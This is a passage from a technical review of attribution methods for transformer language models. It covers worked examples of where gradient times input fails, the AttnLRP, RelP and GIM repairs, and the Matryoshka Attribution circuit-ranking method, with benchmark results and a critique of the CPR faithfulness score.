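It is close to zero if one position has nearly all the weight, or if the positions that share the weight have the same effect on the output. The table gives an example of each case, in which the output is the weighted sum of the values.

| Weights, in proportion | Values | Output | Gradient for the first score | Output without the first position | Output without any position of value 1 |
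|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 : 1 | 1, 0 | 0.990 | 0.0098 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 : 100 : 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.995 | 0.0025 | 0.990 | 0 |

In the first row, the softmax is saturated, so a small change in the score hardly changes the weights, although removing the position destroys the output. In the second row, removing the first position shifts its weight to the second position, which has the same value. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. Activation patching is misleading here too, because it removes one position at a time and measures an effect of only 0.005.

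Normalisation causes a different error. RMSNorm, a common version, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. For the vector $(3,4)$ the divisor is 3.54, so the first output is 0.85. Gradient times input attributes $0.54$ of this output to the first entry and $-0.54$ to the second, and these attributions sum to zero. The sum is always zero, apart from the effect of a tiny stabilising constant, because scaling the whole vector doesn't change the output.

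Gradient times input double counts an activation that affects both factors of a product. This happens in attention, where a head computes its scores by multiplying a query by a key, and both depend on the same activations. Edin and colleagues give the example of an activation of 3, a query of $4\times3=12$ and a key of $5\times3=15$. Setting the activation to zero lowers the product from 180 to 0. But gradient times input gives $3\times(4\cdot15+12\cdot5)=360$, because it counts the full 180 once through the query and again through the key.

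The smooth activation functions in MLP blocks can reverse the sign of an attribution. SiLU, which multiplies $z$ by the logistic function of $z$, has a value of −0.24 at $z=-2$ and a derivative of −0.09. Gradient times input is therefore $+0.18$ for a unit whose output is negative.

### The repairs, operation by operation

Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, extended LRP to these operations. RelP applies a similar set of LRP rules to attribution patching. It keeps the change in activation and replaces the gradient with a coefficient $\rho$ from LRP's backward pass:

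$$\hat c(n)=\big(n(x_{\text{paired}})-n(x)\big)^{\top}\rho_n .$$

Edin and colleagues' method, GIM (gradient interaction modifications), changes the backward pass to account for components that compensate for one another.

| Operation | AttnLRP | RelP | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Treat the divisor as a constant | Treat the divisor as a constant | Treat the divisor as a constant |
| Activation function | $f(z)/z$ | $f(z)/z$ | Plain derivative |
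| Product in a gated MLP block | Halve the signal to each factor | Halve the signal to each factor | Halve the signal to each factor |
| Query times key | Halve the signal to each factor | No signal | Halve the signal to each factor |
| Softmax | Plain derivative | No signal | Derivative at a higher temperature |
| Attention weights times values | Halve the signal to each factor | Full signal to the values | Halve the signal to each factor |

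With a constant divisor, the example vector $(3,4)$ gets scores of $(0.85, 0)$, which sum to the output. This ignores a real effect, since setting the second entry to zero would raise the first output to 1.41. Edin and colleagues leave this effect out on purpose because removing a component shrinks the divisor and makes the remaining components grow, which hides part of what the removed component did.

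Halving the signal gives the correct value of 180 in the query-key example. Achtibat and colleagues derive the same rule from the Shapley value. For SiLU, the ratio $f(z)/z$ is 0.12 at $z=-2$, and multiplying it by the input gives the correct −0.24. The ratio also stays small near $z=0$, unlike for sigmoid units. *How does the Input\*Gradient Framework work?*, a documentation page for AttnLRP's software library, LXT, shows that the equivalence between LRP-epsilon and a modified gradient also holds for these MLP blocks. Only the activation functions, attention and normalisation need modified derivatives, so the method takes little more computation than an ordinary backward pass.

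The three methods differ most at the softmax. AttnLRP's rule for the relevance of score $a_i$ is

$$R_i=a_i\Big(R'_i-s_i\sum_jR'_j\Big),$$

where $R'_j$ is the relevance that arrives at weight $s_j$. This is the ordinary softmax derivative written in terms of relevance, so it still vanishes in both rows of the attention table. It also gives up strict conservation. Achtibat and colleagues justify this by noting that a softmax over $N$ zeros returns $1/N$ for each, so part of its output doesn't come from its inputs. Earlier LRP variants that forced conservation here were often numerically unstable.

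RelP avoids backpropagating through the softmax by treating the attention weights as constants. It can therefore show what information a head copied, but not why the head attended to the position it copied from.

GIM recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature during the backward pass, dividing the scores by a number $T$ to flatten the weights. With $T=2$, the proportions 100 : 100 : 1 become 10 : 10 : 1, and the gradient for the first score rises from 0.0025 to 0.0113, still far below the loss of 0.995 from removing both positions. Edin and colleagues found this rule empirically, through an informal search that kept the techniques that best approximated joint removal and gave faithful explanations.

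### How well the repairs work

Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP with deletion tests, scoring each method by the area between the LeRF and MoRF curves (larger is better). For next-word prediction on Wikipedia with LLaMA 2-7B, gradient times input scored 0.18, integrated gradients 4.05, and AttnLRP 10.93. CP-LRP, a 2022 variant that treats attention weights as constants, scored 7.85, so propagating relevance through the softmax helped even with the softmax's plain derivative.

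On the image transformer ViT-B/16, however, most of the gain came from the gamma rule, an established LRP rule. When Achtibat and colleagues switched CP-LRP's linear layers from the epsilon rule to the gamma rule, its score rose from 2.53 to 6.06, compared with 6.19 for AttnLRP with the gamma rule. They list the need to adjust $\gamma$ for image transformers as a remaining limitation.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested how closely RelP and attribution patching agree with activation patching, using 100 prompt pairs of the Tom-and-Anna kind. RelP agreed more closely across eight models, especially for MLP blocks. For the MLP blocks of GPT-2 Large, it raised the correlation from 0.006 to 0.956. However, activation patching replaces one component at a time, so it understates the importance of components that can stand in for each other.

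*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) measured how large this understatement can be in small transformers trained to sort numbers. Removing a single component with large weight gradients but little individual effect lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing the same components together lowered it by 43.8 points. Ye did not test gradient times input or any of the repairs, but the result shows that a component's importance can depend heavily on which others remain.

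### Matryoshka Attribution

A mask trained on many components at once can account for such dependence. Earlier mask methods for language models followed Fong and Vedaldi in rewarding the desired output and penalising mask size. These methods need a suitable penalty and must train a new mask for each size. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) instead learns a single ordering of components that should work at every size.

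The method learns one score $s_i$ per component, starting from zero, and keeps the language model frozen. Each training step works as follows:

1. Choose a random number $k$ of components to keep, between 1 and one less than the total.
2. Choose a random pair of prompts.
3. Turn the scores into a mask whose values add up to $k$.
4. Run the model on the first prompt while mixing in activations from the second, according to the mask.
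5. Compute the logit difference and adjust the scores to raise it.

The mask in step 3 is the *sigmoid top-k*,

$$\alpha_i=\sigma(s_i+c_k),\qquad \sum_i\alpha_i=k,$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and a numerical search finds the shift $c_k$ that makes the sum correct. With three components it gives these values:

| Scores | Mask for $k=1$ | Mask for $k=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $(0,\ 0,\ 0)$ | $(0.33,\ 0.33,\ 0.33)$ | $(0.67,\ 0.67,\ 0.67)$ |
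| $(2,\ 0,\ -2)$ | $(0.71,\ 0.25,\ 0.04)$ | $(0.96,\ 0.75,\ 0.29)$ |
| $(7,\ 5,\ 3)$ | $(0.71,\ 0.25,\ 0.04)$ | $(0.96,\ 0.75,\ 0.29)$ |

A larger $k$ raises every mask value, so the masks are nested. The last two rows show that adding the same number to all the scores leaves the mask unchanged, so only the differences between scores matter.

In step 4, component $i$ passes on

$$\alpha_i\,F_i(u)+(1-\alpha_i)\,h_i(\text{paired prompt}).$$

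Here $F_i(u)$ is what the component computes from its current inputs $u$, which may already contain replaced activations from earlier layers, and $h_i$ is its activation in an unmodified run on the paired prompt. After training, only the ranking of the components matters, because a test keeps the top $k$ intact and replaces the rest completely. Researchers call the kept components a *circuit*.

Everything the circuit needs must pass through the frozen model, and the same scores apply to every prompt, so the mask's pattern can't encode the answer to a particular prompt. Redundancy is still a problem, because a small circuit needs only one of two interchangeable components, and the other may rank very low even though the model uses both.

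### The link to gradients

The small network from the first section illustrates one step. It computes $y=h_2-h_1$, and at $x=(2,1)$ the two hidden units are 1 and 3. Here $y$ stands for the logit difference, and the paired input is $(0,0)$, where both units are zero. The masked output is $3\alpha_2-\alpha_1$. With two components, $k$ is always 1, so both mask values start at one half.

Let $E_i$ be the derivative of the output with respect to $\alpha_i$. This is gradient times input for component $i$, with the paired prompt as the baseline, computed in the masked run. In the example it is −1 for $h_1$ and 3 for $h_2$. A gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the scores by

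$$\Delta s_i=\eta\,\alpha_i(1-\alpha_i)\,(E_i-\bar E),$$

where $\bar E$ is the average effect, weighted by $\alpha_i(1-\alpha_i)$. The average is 1, so with $\eta=1$ the first step moves the scores from $(0,0)$ to $(-0.5,0.5)$. The first gradient is thus gradient times input with the average subtracted. The factor $\alpha_i(1-\alpha_i)$ concentrates later updates on components near the cut-off. It is 0.25 for a mask value of 0.5 and about 0.01 for a value of 0.99.

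Averaging the first step over all values of $k$ gives a form of integrated gradients. Since every score is still zero, a mask for $k$ out of $N$ components has the value $t=k/N$ everywhere. Changing $k$ therefore moves the model along a path from the paired prompt at $t=0$ to the original prompt at $t=1$. For a large number of components, the expected first step under SGD (stochastic gradient descent, which follows the gradient directly) is

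$$\mathbb E[\Delta s_i]\approx\frac{\eta}{6}\Big(\mathrm{IG}_i-\frac1N\sum_j\mathrm{IG}_j\Big),\qquad \mathrm{IG}_i=\int_0^1 6t(1-t)\,E_i(t)\,dt .$$

The weight $6t(1-t)$ is largest in the middle of the path. Choosing $k$ from a log-uniform distribution, which picks small circuits more often, changes the weight to $2(1-t)$, which is largest at the end near the paired prompt. The path is straight in the mask values but not in the activations, because replacing early components changes what later ones compute.

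Arora and colleagues mostly used the Adam optimiser, which rescales each update. With a very small stabilising constant, Adam's first step depends only on the sign of $E_i-\bar E$, which breaks the link to integrated gradients. A larger constant restores the link, and they needed one to get good results on individual neurons.

After the first step, the method differs from both gradient techniques because the mask values are no longer equal. It then measures each component's effect with stronger components mostly kept and weaker ones mostly replaced.

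### Results on the benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller et al., 2025) has 12 combinations of task and model. The tasks include finding the right name, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. The models range from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1-8B. A method ranks either the model's nodes (the attention heads, MLP blocks and input) or its edges (the connections between nodes). GPT-2 Small has 157 nodes and Llama-3.1-8B has 1,057.

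The benchmark then builds circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the components to all of them. With $L$ for the logit difference, the faithfulness of a circuit is

$$\frac{L(\text{circuit})-L(\text{everything replaced})}{L(\text{full model})-L(\text{everything replaced})}.$$

Faithfulness is 0 when the circuit does nothing and 1 when it matches the full model. The main score, CPR (integrated circuit performance ratio), is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. On the secret test set, Matryoshka Attribution's ranking of edges had an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. Matryoshka Attribution was in first place when Arora and colleagues wrote their paper in September 2026.

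The paper's comparison on nodes covers more methods. The table shows average scores on the validation set and the number of backward passes each method needs per task. DBM is a simple trained mask with a size penalty. The paper gives no average for activation patching, so the table shows the mean of its 12 results, and counts forward passes for this method instead of backward passes.

| Method | Passes per task | Average CPR |
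|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 100–1,000 | 0.46 |
| RelP | 100–1,000 | 0.72 |
| Activation patching | 63,000–144,000 | 1.15 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1,000–10,000 | 1.30 |
| GIM | 100–1,000 | 1.31 |
| AttnLRP | 100–1,000 | 1.32 |
| DBM | 3,000 | 1.48 |
| Matryoshka Attribution without learning | 500 | 1.33 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 500 | 2.06 |
| Matryoshka Attribution, trained ten times as long | 5,000 | 2.30 |

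AttnLRP and GIM match integrated gradients with a tenth of the computation, so the hand-made repairs are worth having. Both methods also beat activation patching, which measures each component's effect exactly but only in isolation. This result supports Edin and colleagues' argument that interactions between components matter.

RelP's low score is surprising given its correlation of 0.956. On the name task with GPT-2 Small it scored 0.25, about the same as a random order. Letting the signal pass through the query and key again raised this to 1.41, but the average over all tasks rose only to 0.85. A method can evidently agree well with the effects of single components and still not find a good circuit, though differences between the two test setups may explain some of the gap.

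Without learning, Matryoshka Attribution scores about the same as integrated gradients, as the derivation predicts. The gain from 1.33 to 2.06 therefore comes from the later training steps. Much of the method's gain over older mask methods comes from covering all mask sizes in one run. Arora and colleagues also trained separate masks at many sizes and used the appropriate one at each point of the test. This took about 50 times as much compute and came within 0.21 of Matryoshka Attribution's average on the test set.

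The learned rankings are fairly stable. Across three random seeds the average CPR varied by about 0.04, but on the harder multiple-choice science questions with Llama it varied by 0.43. Rankings also transferred between related tasks, which makes it unlikely that the scores merely fit quirks of one set of prompts. The rankings for subtraction, addition and month arithmetic all put the same two attention heads of Llama near the top, and rankings transferred better between tasks with more similar scores.

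### What a CPR of 5.6 means

Faithfulness has no upper limit. If the full model's logit difference is 2 and it falls to 0 when everything is replaced, a circuit that reaches 11 has a faithfulness of 5.5. Such a circuit doesn't reproduce the model's behaviour, because it favours the right answer far more strongly than the model does. It probably leaves out components that reduce the logit difference. In the small network, keeping $h_2$ and replacing $h_1$ gives 3 instead of 2, a faithfulness of 1.5, and training selects this circuit. Preservation masks for images had the same flaw.

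Arora and colleagues make this criticism themselves. They add that CPR measures area on a linear scale of circuit size, so half of the area comes from circuits with 50% to 100% of the components. A random order of components scores about 0.25 there, only because faithfulness must reach 1 once the circuit contains every component.

They therefore propose *compactness*. At each size, they calculate the share of prompt pairs on which the circuit gives the right answer a higher logit than the other answer, then average this share over a logarithmic scale of size. The benchmark also has its own distance score, CMD (integrated circuit-model distance), intended to measure how closely a circuit matches the full model. The next table compares three invented rankings. Its last column uses the gap between faithfulness and 1 as the distance at each size, and lower values are better.

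| Ranking | CPR | Compactness | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the model exactly at every size | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Does nothing up to 5%, then has a faithfulness of 5.5 from 10% to 50% | 4.0 | 0.38 | 3.1 |
| Does nothing until it includes every component | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

The second ranking's CPR is four times that of a perfect ranking. The perfect ranking scores best on compactness, but compactness depends only on which logit is higher, so logit differences of 2 and 11 count the same. Only the distance penalises a circuit for exceeding the model's logit difference, and the second circuit ranks last on it.

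The choice matters for the edge rankings, where the CPR scores are highest. These are averages on the validation set:

| Method | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.61 | 0.94 |
| Edge Pruning, a trained mask with a target size | 2.53 | 0.56 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 6.59 | 0.83 |
| Matryoshka Attribution, log-uniform $k$ and SGD | 5.89 | 0.94 |

The version with the highest CPR is worse than integrated gradients at finding small circuits that give the right answer. Training on small circuits more often and using SGD improves the learned ranking, but only enough to match integrated gradients on this measure.

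Changing the training loss gives more direct evidence. Arora and colleagues trained node rankings on ten tasks with several losses, then measured CPR and compactness. KL divergence measures how much two next-token distributions differ.

| Training loss | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 1.67 | 0.52 |
| Cross-entropy on the right answer | 1.26 | 0.52 |
| KL divergence | 0.98 | 0.52 |
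| CMD | 0.96 | 0.52 |

Compactness is the same for all four, so the circuits are equally good at giving the right answer at small sizes. The CPR above 1 comes from a loss that rewards ever larger logit differences. Matryoshka Attribution can evidently also be trained to match the model, and comparing those versions with AttnLRP and integrated gradients on CMD would test its value more fairly than the leaderboard does.

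A method can even score a high CPR while failing to find the relevant parts of the model. Earlier causal experiments had identified neurons in layer 18 of Llama involved in addition. When applied to individual neurons on this task, DBM scored a CPR of 3.55 and a node-pruning mask 3.33, against 0.99 for integrated gradients, but both masks ranked the known neurons no better than chance. Matryoshka Attribution ranked them very highly with a suitable optimiser setting, at least as well as integrated gradients, but did no better than chance with Adam's usual tiny epsilon.

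The ranking also depends on how the training replaces components. The standard version replaces the low-ranked components and is trained to keep the original answer. Another version replaces the high-ranked ones and is trained to produce the paired prompt's answer. Each did better on tests that used the same kind of replacement as its training, much as deletion and preservation masks did for images. Replacing activations with zeros instead of values from the paired prompt also made some of the strong gradient methods perform worse.

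### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical reason to train on a task directly. According to Arora and colleagues' summary, a method that is both complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model responds to local changes in its input. Integrated gradients is both complete and linear, where *linear* means that the attributions for a sum of functions are the sums of the attributions for each function.

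Two components show how this can happen. Let $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ run from 0 (replaced) to 1 (kept), and let

$$y=\alpha_1+\big(5\alpha_2-4\alpha_2^2\big).$$

Each term rises from 0 to 1 overall, so a complete and linear method must give both components a score of 1. These equal scores can't show that, when both components are fully kept, slightly weakening the first lowers $y$ while slightly weakening the second raises it.

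Arora and colleagues say that the theorem doesn't apply to their method. Its scores aren't complete, because adding a constant to all of them changes their sum but not the masks. They aren't linear either. With a single component, $k$ alone determines the mask, so the score stays at zero whatever the component does. Linearity would then force every score to be zero. Their more important argument is that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend optimising directly for the task of interest, which Matryoshka Attribution does.

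The first argument is limited because falling outside the theorem is no evidence that a method gives correct answers. A random ranking is neither complete nor linear, so it falls outside the theorem too. Matryoshka Attribution also fails on the example. Both masks start at one half, where the effects of the two components are 1 and $5-8\times0.5=1$. The centred effects are zero, so the scores never change and the components stay tied.

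Direct optimisation is the better argument, but it only helps with the question that the loss encodes. Training on the standard loss finds components that keep the logit difference high when the rest take their values from a paired prompt. A user has to train on a different loss to find out what happens after a small change, or which components the model needs for its actual logit difference of 2. Arora and colleagues also compute their scores over a whole dataset, not for a single prompt. They suggest training a function that computes scores for each prompt.
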